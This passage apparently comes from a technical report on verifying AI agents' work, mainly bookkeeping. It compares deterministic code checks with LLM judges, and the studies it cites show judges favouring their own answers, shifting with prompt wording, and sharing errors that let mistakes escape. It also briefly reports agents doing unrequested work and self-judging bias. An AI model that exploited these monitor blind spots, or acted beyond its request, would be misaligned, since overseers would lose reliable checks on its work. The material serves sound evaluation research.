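On the programming tasks, most of the 12 judges had bias ratios significantly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.78 and GPT-5 scored 20. GPT-5's bias is less serious than its ratio suggests, because it gave the right verdict on 97% of the criteria and must almost never have passed other models' mistakes. On the simpler text criteria, only two judges had a statistically significant bias. Objective criteria therefore don't remove the bias, but its size varies a lot between models and tasks.

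Hiding the author's name doesn't seem to work well against a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although the researchers had expected an increase. A judge may prefer answers that resemble what it would have written.

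Krumdick and colleagues found a bias strong enough that they excluded Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was also the judge, from one of their comparisons. In APEX-Accounting, DeepSeek-v4-Flash gave its own attempts 37.1%, which would have placed it near seventh of the nine models. The researchers read this as a sign that it didn't favour itself much. The score rules out extreme favouritism, but an independent judge might have given the same work a few points less.

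Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, as is using a panel of judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias without eliminating it. In the accounting test, a vote among the open-weight judges agreed with the experts on 98.1% of the criteria, compared with 97.1% for the single judge.

### Different wording, different verdict

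A judge's verdict can also depend on how the developer phrases the question. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges pairs of instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". Since a judge may also disagree with itself when nothing changes, they ran each version twice and calculated:

*effect of wording = agreement between the two versions − agreement between identical runs*

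If a judge gives the same verdict 97% of the time when a prompt is repeated and 92% of the time when it is reworded, the rewording lowers agreement by five percentage points.

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks in the test. The largest drop, roughly three times the next largest, came when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. This is a reason to prefer yes-or-no questions, but the scale isn't the whole explanation. Asking whether a summary is coherent is vague in any format, and coherence remained the least stable task when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories. A developer can test for the problem by writing each question in two ways and checking where the answers differ.

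### Repeated runs

Turning off random sampling made two set-ups in Afoud and Wu's tests give the same results every time, but it doesn't make every judge consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times each, with identical input and random sampling off. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 prompts. For the other 10 prompts, two runs chosen at random disagreed about a third of the time. The overall winner was the same in every run.

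*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found a larger effect. In an identical rerun, 21.2% of individual outcomes changed, although the total score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The researchers had chosen two models of nearly equal quality, so many of the comparisons were close. Both studies also asked which of two answers was better, so their rates may not apply to pass-or-fail questions about a ledger. Stable totals are reassuring when ranking models, but a firm needs the right verdict on each entry because errors on different entries don't cancel out in its books.

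Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority vote reduces random variation in its answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it took an average of 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50. Voting doesn't correct consistent errors, such as a judge that wrongly classifies laptops as expenses every time.

### Guidelines and further evidence

One reply to these problems is that many tests give the judge too little to work with. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, tested this on agents that diagnose three abdominal diseases. Their method finds a clinical guideline for the agent's diagnosis and asks a judge whether each of the agent's steps follows it. From the judge's internal probabilities for "yes" and "no", the program calculates a score *s* between 0 and 1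 for each step, then adds the scores up:

*evidence = Σ 0.5ᵀ⁻ⁱ × log(sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ))*

Here *T* is the number of steps and *i* is the position of a step. A score of 0.5 adds nothing, while a higher score counts for the diagnosis and a lower one counts against it. Each step has half the weight of the next because the agent has little information at the start. With scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the total is about −1.04, because the low last score outweighs the high first one. A statistical model fitted to 100 labelled runs then converts the total into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

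The researchers added these parts one at a time and measured the chance that a correct run scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also measured the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual success rate.

| Judge | Correct run scores higher | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the case and the diagnosis | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Also sees the agent's steps | 0.69 | 0.37 |
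| Also has a guideline | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Adds up the evidence from each step | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| Calibrated on labelled runs | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The guideline produced the largest single gain in telling right from wrong, but it had to be detailed. The complete method scored 0.86 with the full text and 0.76 with a short abstract. Calibration barely improved the ranking but made the stated confidence far more trustworthy, which matters if a pipeline must decide when to involve a person.

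For uncertain cases, the method collects more evidence by adding another guideline and checking whether the agent's steps fit the guidelines for rival diagnoses equally well. This improved a version that began with three guidelines from 0.91 to 0.95, with most of the gain coming from a fairly small share of the cases. The comparison with rivals also applies directly to bookkeeping. A judge that tests the laptop entry only against the firm's expenses policy may well find that a business purchase in September fits. Testing the entry against the equipment policy as well would show that the equipment policy fits better.

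The experiment used small models and medical cases, so the size of these gains may not carry over to ledgers. More evidence helps only if it contains the deciding fact. The judge in OpenComputer could request more screenshots but still missed errors that no screenshot showed. Krumdick and colleagues gave their judge tools for reading company filings and Excel files, and it still scored the agents' work higher than people did. Extra freedom may also make a judge less repeatable. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a judge inside an agent program instead of calling the model directly, its repeated verdicts agreed much less often.

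## How should the two kinds of check be combined?

A firm that uses both code and a judge has to decide what information each check gets, when each one runs, and which verdict counts when they disagree.

### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement runs the code first and sends only what passes to the judge:

*agent's work → code → judge → accepted*

If either check fails, the work goes back to the agent or to a person. For the September books, code first confirms that the entries balance and that the cash agrees with the bank statement. The judge reads the invoices only after the code checks pass, so the firm doesn't pay for a judge to review books that don't balance.

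The two checks can also run in parallel:

*agent's work → code and judge, separately → a program combines the verdicts*

Sigloch and Benzmüller use this parallel arrangement for their damage reports and run each check as a separate process. If the neural network times out, the system restarts only the network and keeps the results from the code. Parallel checks can finish sooner, but the firm pays for a judge's verdict even on work that the code rejects. In return, it gets both verdicts on the same work, which it needs to measure how often the two checks miss the same errors. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of agents that hand work to each other, uses a parallel judge for this purpose. In one set-up, code makes the decision and a language model judges the same input, so the researchers can compare the two.

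In another arrangement, a model extracts the facts and code applies the rule:

*document → model extracts facts → code checks the facts and applies the rule → verdict*

The laptop policy works this way if a model classifies the purchase and code applies the threshold. A wrong fact leads to a wrong verdict even if the rule is right, so the code should first compare the facts with the document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system for businesses that looks up each extracted value in the source. The system also checks that an invoice's lines add up to its total and that its date comes before the due date. These checks would catch an invented price, but probably not a repair misclassified as "new equipment", because the invoice may not state the category.

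A model can also translate the rule itself into code. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) applies this method to an assistant that controls car functions. Under one written rule, when the air conditioning goes on, the assistant must close any window that is more than 20% open. A model turns this into a short rule that specifies the tool for reading the windows, the threshold of 20 and the command for closing a window. If the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, code returns the two commands that the assistant left out. The code computes the state the car would be in after the proposed actions, so it also catches a draft that would itself open the windows too far.

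Combining the two kinds of check requires deciding which rules code can settle. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can make that decision. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. Four models sorted 832 conditions into those that code can check and those that need judgement. They agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on regulatory text. Of the 24 conditions that needed judgement in one working agent's rules, the models assigned between 29% and 71% to code. These shares are approximate because a language model supplied the reference labels for the agent's rules.

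A firm that is unsure whether code can check a condition should send it to the judge. Using a judge to compare dates only wastes a call, but using code to decide what is "material" lets violations through unnoticed. A small firm can have a person sort its rules once, in advance.

The remaining arrangement has a judge investigate with deterministic tools that it must use:

*agent's work → judge chooses evidence and runs the required checks → verdict*

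*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking figures in XBRL filings. A model decides which facts to look up, and code does the sums and applies the rules. In the paper's example, a company reports assets of 100, but its current and non-current assets are 60 and 45, which add up to 105. The model normally cannot submit a verdict until it has run three checks, which cover signs, totals and breakdowns such as business segments. If it tries to submit one earlier, the program rejects it and lists the missing checks.

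This requirement has two gaps. A check can run without reaching a conclusion, and a model that uses up its 20 steps has to give a verdict even if some checks never ran. In a ledger pipeline, "not enough information" would be a safer result in both cases. The arrangement suits questions where nobody knows in advance which evidence will matter, such as why the books and the bank statement differ by 100.

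### Who may reject, and who may override?

In any of these arrangements, a judge could be allowed to reject work that code passed, approve work that code rejected, or both. Letting the judge reject work can catch errors that code missed but may add false alarms, while letting it overturn rejections can remove false alarms but may let real errors through.

Doctors who combine two tests face the same choice. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes a "believe the positive" rule, which counts a patient as ill if either test is positive, and a "believe the negative" rule, which requires both to be positive. Believing the positive finds more of the ill patients than either test alone, but it also raises more false alarms, with a false-alarm rate as high as the sum of the two tests' rates. Believing the negative raises fewer false alarms but finds fewer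 of the ill patients.

A correctly coded invariant raises no false alarms, so there is no benefit in letting a judge cancel its rejections. A rule that only usually holds, such as "no asset has a negative balance", raises some false alarms, and a judge or a person should be able to clear them. The firm should therefore decide separately for each check whether a judge or a person can override it.

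Bouchekir and colleagues classify findings that code can establish with certainty as "hard", and these always send the draft back. They classify uncertain findings as "advisory", and a language model may confirm or discard them. The model can't overturn a hard finding or add findings of its own, so a bad answer from it can at most cause some warnings to be missed. The drawback is that the model can't report an error that no check has flagged.

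Wang and colleagues, by contrast, let their models report violations that the code missed but not discard ones that it found. Allowing these additional reports helped some models and hurt another. The ban on discarding findings is an instruction in the prompt, but a firm could enforce it more reliably in the program that combines the verdicts.

The firm also has to decide what happens when a check gives no verdict. *Signed but Not Safe* counts an unreadable answer from its judge as no objection. Bouchekir and colleagues ignore a check that crashes, so that a faulty check can't block a good reply. That may be acceptable while a driver is waiting for an answer, but in a ledger it would let unchecked entries through. The pipeline should hold such an entry and record an error.

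### How many errors escape?

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. Deterministic checks catch half of the wrong ones and raise no false alarms. The judge then reviews the other 950, catches 80% of the remaining wrong outputs and rejects 10% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent produces | 100 | 900 |
| Code rejects | 50 | 0 |
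| Judge rejects | 40 | 90 |
| Pipeline accepts | 10 | 810 |

Ten errors pass both checks. With code alone, 5.3% of the accepted outputs would be wrong, and adding the judge reduces this to 1.2%. But the judge also rejects 90 correct outputs, so only 90 of the 180 total rejections are justified. Of the judge's own 130 rejections, only 40 are justified, because most of the outputs it checks are correct.

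The general rule is:

*joint miss rate = code's miss rate × judge's miss rate on the errors that code missed*

If code misses 50 of 100 errors and the judge misses 20% of those 50, 10 errors escape both checks. The judge's miss rate on all 100 errors can give a wrong estimate of how many escape. A judge that catches 80 of the 100 might catch all 50 that code also catches but only 30 of the other 50, so 20 would escape. If its 20 misses were all errors that code catches, none would escape. A developer should therefore test the judge on errors that the code misses.

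Now suppose the judge may also clear work that code rejected, and that it wrongly clears a fifth of those 50 outputs. Ten more errors escape:

| Judge's recall on errors that code missed | Code's rejections are final | Judge clears a fifth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 escape | 20 escape |
| 60% | 20 escape | 30 escape |

The firm gets nothing in return for these extra errors, because the code had raised no false alarms for the judge to remove.

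### Why extra judges add less than expected

Two checks often catch the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this for medical tests. If two tests tend to agree, the second catches a smaller share of the cases the first missed. Code and a judge may overlap fairly little in the errors they catch and miss, because code tests the sums and the judge reads the invoices, while several judges reading the same invoice overlap much more.

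A standard formula converts a panel of *k* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors:

*effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)*

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item.

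Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how correlation between checks affects a series in which every check must accept an answer. In the example, half of the initial answers are wrong, each check misses 30% of the errors on average, and no check rejects a correct answer. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. The errors that survive the early checks are the ones this type of check finds hardest to catch, so later checks miss more than 30% of them. These figures come from a mathematical model, and real judges may behave differently.

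Extra judges also reject more correct work. If five judges each raise false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, independently, at least one of them will reject 41% of correct outputs. Han shows that adding checks can eventually make the accepted answers less reliable, because the checks remove correct answers faster than wrong ones. Han recommends using a different model family, another source of evidence or a tool-based check instead of adding more checks of the same kind. For the September books, a separate equipment list would probably help more than a third model reading the same invoice.

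KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) raises a similar concern about agents that take over separate accounting roles. A team of people brings different perspectives, but if all the agents use one model, a single flaw can affect every role.

### Does the order matter?

If every rejection is final and each check always gives the same verdict on the same output, the order of the checks doesn't affect what the pipeline accepts, because an output must pass both.

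The order does affect the cost. In the example, running the code first means the judge reads 950 outputs instead of 1,000, a saving of 5%. If the code rejected 400 outputs, the saving would be 40%. The checks in *Signed but Not Safe* take microseconds, so there is little reason to run such code last, but running it first won't cut the judge's bill much when most of the agent's work passes the code checks.

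Order can change the outcome when these conditions don't hold. A judge that sees the code's verdict may be influenced by it, and after a retry the next check runs on different work. The outcome also changes if the judge reviews only what code rejected, because the 50 errors that code passed never reach it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in medicine. If only patients with a positive first test get a second one, some ill patients whom a poor first test misses never get the better test.

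### Limited retries and refusals

Afoud and Wu propose an agent design called VReAct in which every verdict is binding rather than advisory. It treats the original request, the plan and the individual steps as separate levels, each with its own checks. A rejection sends the work back to the level that failed. Each level has a limited number of retries, and when they run out, the system refuses to answer and names that level.

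For the September books, such a refusal might be "bank check failed, 300 unexplained". A bookkeeper can act on that, whereas an agent that keeps trying until its budget runs out leaves only a long log. The retry limit also matters because each retry gives the agent another chance to produce a wrong result that passes.

The evidence for VReAct is a small pilot of 47 runs on five questions, all with one model of 8 billion parameters. The researchers built the checks on steps and final answers and some checks on the plan, but not the intended check on how the steps fit together. Without checks, the agent answered no question in 20 runs. Ten runs stopped at a limit of 12 steps, and in the ten without a limit, the agent kept calling the same tool until the provider cut it off. With deterministic checks and no planning step, the agent answered correctly in eight of ten runs and refused in the other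 two, though five of the ten runs were exact repeats.

The researchers counted a correction when a rejection led to a different answer that the checks then accepted, so a corrected answer could still be wrong. Eight of the 24 rejections by code led to corrections, as did one of the three by judges. The versions with checks also had controls that stopped the agent from repeating an action, and those controls alone might explain much of the improvement. No version gave a confident wrong answer, so the pilot doesn't show how well the checks catch plausible mistakes.

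A judge that reviewed the agent's plans rejected all five, usually because the plan could not guarantee what a search would find. No plan can guarantee that, so the retries were wasted. A judge's objection should name something the agent can change.

Retries also take time. Bouchekir and colleagues' system revises each draft until the checks find no problems or it reaches the round limit. On 30 tasks, its success rate on a single try was 66.7%, compared with 60.0% for a simpler baseline. It used 362,000 tokens per try, compared with the baseline's 82,000, and took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2.

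### When should a person decide?

In the worked example, the 50 outputs that code rejected can go straight back to the agent, because a broken invariant needs no judgement. The judge's 130 rejections are harder to handle, because 90 of those outputs were correct. A person may have to sort them, along with the cases where the judge returned "cannot tell" or the agent ran out of retries.

The amount of review can depend on the risk. In *Before You Let the Agents Run the Close*, Fulmore (2026) advises a light check for a small bank match that follows a fixed rule, but says an agent's estimate of an expense the firm hasn't been billed for yet should get the same review as a human analyst's. Fulmore also recommends tracking the agent's error rate and deciding in advance what rate would make the firm stop using it.

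A human reviewer, like a model, needs a specific question. Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes experts who received more than 2,500 words of documentation from an agent, read the first 10 to 20 lines and said it looked good. The article recommends listing the rules the agent extracted and asking the expert to confirm or correct each one. In the laptop example, the reviewer can answer the same narrow question as the judge instead of approving the September books as a whole.

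### Sampling the accepted work

If people look only at rejected work, the firm learns how many false alarms it has but not how many errors it misses. Someone therefore also has to check a random sample of the accepted work. If a share *p* of that work is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

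The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If a reviewer finds no errors in 60 outputs, the error rate is probably below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 outputs without an error. The interval used earlier for false alarms requires about 380, because it sets a lower limit as well as an upper one and so allows a smaller chance of being wrong on each side.

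A random sample can contain no errors even when some accepted outputs are wrong. The example pipeline accepted 820 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and a random sample of 60 has a 47% chance of missing all 10. If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample of *n* outputs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. If the reviewer finds one, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*. Reviewers also miss errors. In the spreadsheet experiments described earlier, they found 60% on average, which would raise the limit for a sample with no errors found from 3/*n* to 5/*n*.

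### What COSO asks for

COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) covers many of these decisions. COSO, a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, publishes a widely used framework for internal control, the procedures that keep a company's operations and reports reliable. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), the February publication helps companies apply the 2013 framework and is not a new set of required controls.

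The guidance tells companies to treat a model's outputs as claims that need validation, and to scale human review to the risk. In one example, an agent reconciles accounts and posts an entry automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. All other entries go to a person, with enough context to decide. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company must then sample the results to confirm they are still accurate.

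COSO also recommends that different people configure and review the automatic posting. When someone overrides a result, the reason should stay attached to the transaction. COSO suggests tracking measures such as how often people override or reverse entries and how long exceptions wait for review. The company should redo some reconciliations by hand from time to time.

The evidence a company must keep depends on whether it *relies* on the AI, meaning it uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works. If a model matches entries to documents and a manager approves the entries using only the model's output, the company is relying on the model. It must then record the prompt, settings and model version, justify its sampling, and show how it resolved exceptions. If a person repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items, COSO does not count the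 model's use as reliance, and less evidence may be enough. The guidance gives no sample sizes, but a company could use the 3/*n* rule to choose one and explain the choice.

Reviewers who only sample accepted entries can't find missing ones. In one of COSO's cases, a model used past invoices to record expected expenses. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the model stopped recording the monthly expense. The accounting team noticed the gap only when it compared the month's figures with its expectations, and it then added an alert for changes in billing patterns. As with the missing hosting bill, the reviewer has to start from records outside the ledger, in this case the supplier contracts.

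## Does the combination catch more errors than either part alone?

The combination can catch more errors than either part alone, but the gain depends on how much the code already catches and on which model does the judging. In the most detailed test on financial data, the best combination scored one percentage point higher than the code alone, and the worst scored almost nine points lower.

That test used AUDITFLOW, the system described earlier, in which a model normally has to run three checks before submitting a verdict. In the October 2026 version of the study, Wang and colleagues ran the code alone, six models with the code, and several reduced versions of the system.

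### A thousand known violations

The cases come from 548 annual and quarterly reports that 319 companies filed between 2021 and 2026. Each case is one figure for one period, and an official rules engine had already recorded a violation for it.

| Rule | Cases | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 578 | A figure that should be positive is negative |
| Totals | 351 | Assets are 100, but their parts add up to 105 |
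| Breakdowns | 71 | Sales by region do not add up to total sales |

Three auditors running on the same model work on each figure. The Compliance Auditor starts from the rules that apply to the figure and then looks up the facts. The Forensic Auditor starts from the filing, must look up the figure's history there, and then runs the same checks. If the two disagree about the verdict or about which rule the company broke, a Senior Auditor with no tools reads both reports and tells the other auditors what to recheck, for up to three more rounds. Code then combines the two reports using fixed weights, such as 0.95 for a reported sign violation and 0.70 for a breakdown, and ignores the auditors' stated confidence.

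A case counts as correct only if the system returns both the reported value and the value that the rule implies, such as 100 and 105. GPT-5-mini labels each case by comparing the two numbers with the reference answer. Two of the researchers, both with expertise in finance, reviewed 100 of these labels and agreed with 98. This scoring is stricter than checking only whether the system noticed a violation. GPT-6.1 Sol recognised 94.8% of the violations but returned the right numbers for only 84.0%.

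### Code, models and both together

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Code alone | 86.70% |
| Code and auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.70% |
| Code and auditors, GPT-4o | 87.00% |
| Code and auditors, Qwen3.5-397B | 86.70% |
| Code and auditors, GPT-6.1 Sol | 84.00% |
| Code and auditors, Fino1-14B | 83.90% |
| Code and auditors, Qwen3.6-27B | 78.00% |
| A single agent with the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.60% |

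With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditors corrected 11 of the 133 cases that the code got wrong and spoiled one of the 867 that it got right. If a change were equally likely to fix a case or spoil one, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be:

*2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² ≈ 0.006*

The gain is therefore probably real, though small. GPT-4o fixed four cases and spoiled one. The same calculation gives 0.375 for that result, so chance could easily explain it.

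Three models lowered the score, although the prompt prohibited discarding any violation that the code had found. The code's result still has to pass through the model, which may name the wrong rule or return an answer that the program can't use. The single agent also scored lower than the code alone, and about four fifths of that gap comes from the agent's higher rate of unusable answers. Its output lacked the two required values in 19.1% of cases, compared with 4.5% for the code.

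The single agent's result is also weak evidence for using several auditors, because that agent used the Forensic Auditor's method. In a sample of 300 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Forensic Auditor alone scored 69.67%, while the Compliance Auditor alone scored 88.33%, almost the same as the full system's 88.67%. Starting from the rules, as the Compliance Auditor does, seems to have helped more than adding a second auditor.

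Removing the deterministic checks lowered the score far more than removing an auditor. Without the checks, the models could still look up facts but had to make the comparisons themselves. On the same 300 cases, the score fell from 83.33% to 23.33% with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 88.67% to 62.00% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Agents that can write their own checks need AUDITFLOW less. On 100 difficult cases, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 solved 83 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra solved 85 with only the filings, the question and a description of the rules. When they also had AUDITFLOW's tools, they solved 91 and 93. Neither agent solved any of the seven breakdown cases, with or without the tools.

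### Overrides with narrow and wide rules

Wang and colleagues then varied how much the code covered and how much freedom the auditors had.

The sign rule lists figures that should never be negative. A narrow version of the check left out many figures on this list that normally have a credit balance, because some of them can correctly be negative. Retained earnings, for example, turn negative when a company's past losses exceed its past profits. A wide version tested the credit balances as well. This one change raised the score of the code alone from 58.8% to 86.7% on the full set of 1,000.

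The researchers then ran each version twice on the same 300 cases. In the first run, the auditors had to follow the code's results. In the second, they could override the code by reporting a violation it had missed, as long as they declared the override and cited evidence for it.

| Model | Sign check | Must follow the code | May add violations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Narrow | 69.67% | 84.33% | +14.67 |
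| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wide | 86.67% | 88.67% | +2.00 |
| GPT-4o | Narrow | 62.67% | 73.67% | +11.00 |
| GPT-4o | Wide | 86.67% | 86.67% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Narrow | 68.33% | 59.67% | −8.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Wide | 80.00% | 77.67% | −2.33 |

The narrow check missed many violations that a good judge could find. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered about 86% of what the wide check would have added, and GPT-4o about 46%. Adding a judge to the wide check, which already covered those violations, gained little.

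Qwen3.6-27B probably did worse on at least some cases because an auditor reported a rule that wasn't broken. The score depends on the numbers, and a program picks the expected value according to the rules that the auditors report. If an auditor wrongly adds a broken totals rule to a case that is really about signs, the program can replace a correct number with a wrong one. The auditors could therefore lower the score even though every case was a violation and they could only add violations.

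For the two better models, widening the check helped more than allowing overrides did, and it doesn't require calling a model for every figure. A firm whose judge keeps making the same kind of override should consider writing a rule for it.

### What the test leaves out

Every case was a violation, so the test could not measure false alarms. This matters most for the wide sign check, which may reject a company that correctly reports a negative figure. The 1,000 cases included no such company. Strict scoring does little to reveal this problem. The expected value in a sign case is just the reported value with its sign reversed, so a program that flagged every negative number would do well on the 578 sign cases. Most figures in a real filing are correct, so false alarms could easily outnumber the errors found, as they did in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs.

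*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a system that screens agents' actions and found that adding a judge to the rules cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. In a follow-up with the same name (*AgentTrust*, 2026), the judge could intervene only when it was confident, and misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% while false alarms stayed at 2.1%.

Companies can use a judge daily without knowing either rate. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes agents that change code across thousands of software components. Deterministic checks first format, build and test each change, and a judge then compares the change with the original instructions. Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, usually because the agent had done something nobody asked for. The agent corrected its work in half of those cases. The judge therefore rejects some work that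 passes the tests, but Spotify had not yet evaluated its accuracy, so nobody knew how many of those rejections were false alarms.

### Facts from a model, verdict from a prover

In AUDITFLOW, a model decides which violations to report. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model only to break the user's request into simple conditions and extract the facts from the agent's log. A *prover*, a program that works out whether a statement follows from given facts, then determines whether the agent met every condition.

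In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The total of $750 is within the budget, but the hotel starts a day early, so the prover rejects the booking. A judge that reads the whole log at once might overlook the one-day difference.

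Zhou and colleagues compared this design with ordinary judges on logs from seven agent models, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. Averaged over the seven models, the accuracy was:

| Task | Judge alone | Judge that can write Python | Model and prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting unsafe use of tools | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Checking a customer's conditions | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| Detecting invented results | 65% | 75% | 94% |

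Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over Python to mathematical proof, which covers every possible input, not just those someone tested. That explanation isn't convincing for the Paris trip, where the prover receives fixed values such as 750 and 800, and a line of Python comparing them would give the same answer. The gain may come mainly from making the model answer narrow questions, which the Python version did not require. The experiment changed both the checking method and the questions, so it can't show how much each contributed.

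The answers treated as correct in this test came from a majority vote among GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the scores measure agreement with other models, one of which was also the judge. Most of the remaining errors arose when the model left out a condition or misread a fact, and the prover can't detect either mistake.

*VeriFin* (2026) applies a similar design to claims about company filings. A claim can have correct arithmetic but use the wrong period, unit or formula, so the system has to establish the right facts and calculation before the prover compares the numbers.

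Code is especially useful when an answer has to be complete, because one omission makes a list wrong and code doesn't skip items. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a test on 100 agreements in 376 documents. A model alone answered questions about single decisions correctly, but when it had to list every agreement that met a condition, it got none of six lists exactly right. When rules compiled the lists and the model only read the documents, all ten answers were correct.

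### A verifier that keeps its counterexamples

A judge can also write new deterministic checks for the case it is judging. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* on 445 recorded runs of coding agents, five for each of 89 command-line tasks. For each task, the verifier had to pick a successful run from the five. In 53 tasks, the runs had either all passed the benchmark's tests or all failed them, so only the other 36 measure how well a verifier chooses.

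The system divides the work among several calls to one model:

1. One call turns the task into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's account of what it did.
2. A second call looks for requirements that are missing or too strict.
3. Further calls choose a test for each requirement and run it on a copy of the files that the agent left behind.
4. Another call reviews whether each test really settles its requirement.
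5. Ordinary code computes the verdict. A test that crashes or can't run never counts as a pass.

The verifier chose correctly in 30 of the 36 tasks. A simpler judge, which used the same model (GPT-5.6 Luna) to score runs from their transcripts, chose correctly in 24. One weakness was that its scores barely differed, with 139 of 180 falling between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The comparison favours the new system in some ways. It could inspect the files, while the other judge read only the transcript. It took tens of minutes per run, while the other judge took seconds per comparison. It also received credit if a successful run tied for first place. The best published result for the simpler method, with a different model, is about 28 of 36, only two tasks behind the new system.

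The tests that the system keeps may be more useful than the better choices. In one task, an agent had to write a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of small matrices and its eigenvector. The program passed the benchmark, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one on which it broke the condition stated in the task. That input combined a number of about −5.4 × 10²³ with numbers below 1. Rounding removed the small numbers, so a subtraction that should have left a small remainder gave exactly zero.

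The benchmark missed the fault because its correctness tests used only one random table of each size. A separate speed test used 100 more tables of each size but did not check the answers. The verifier saved the failing input and the program's output, so anyone can rerun the test without trusting the model that found it. A developer could then add the input to the deterministic checks permanently.

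Sun and colleagues also let a working agent use the verifier before it finished:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software flaws) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The verifier increased the running time about tenfold. An agent without the verifier might also have solved more tasks with that much extra time, but the study did not test this.

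### A small verifier and the model that wrote the workbook

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes a commercial agent that checks its spreadsheet edits with both code and a model. Claude Opus 4.6 edits a workbook, LibreOffice recalculates it, and a separate program reads the values back. A small model with about 4 billion parameters, trained for this job, compares the values with the request. If they don't match, Claude Opus 4.6 tries to repair the workbook.

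The check ran on 397 tasks from a public spreadsheet benchmark:

| | Correct workbook | Wrong workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier rejects | 0 | 8 |

The verifier rejected 8 of the 40 wrong workbooks, a recall of 20%, and raised no false alarms. The agent repaired 6 of the 8, which lifted the system's score on all 400 tasks from 89.75% to 91.25%. Many of the repaired workbooks had formulas that LibreOffice evaluated differently than the agent expected, so the error became visible only after recalculation.

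Dastidar gives a formula for the accuracy after checking and repair:

*accuracy after = p × (1 − f × b) + (1 − p) × c × r*

Here *p* is the share of outputs that were initially correct, *c* is the verifier's recall, and *r* is the share of detected errors that the agent repairs. *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *b* is the share of false alarms where the attempted repair ruins correct work. With *p* at about 90%, *c* at 20%, *r* at 75% and no false alarms, accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points, which matches the measured gain.

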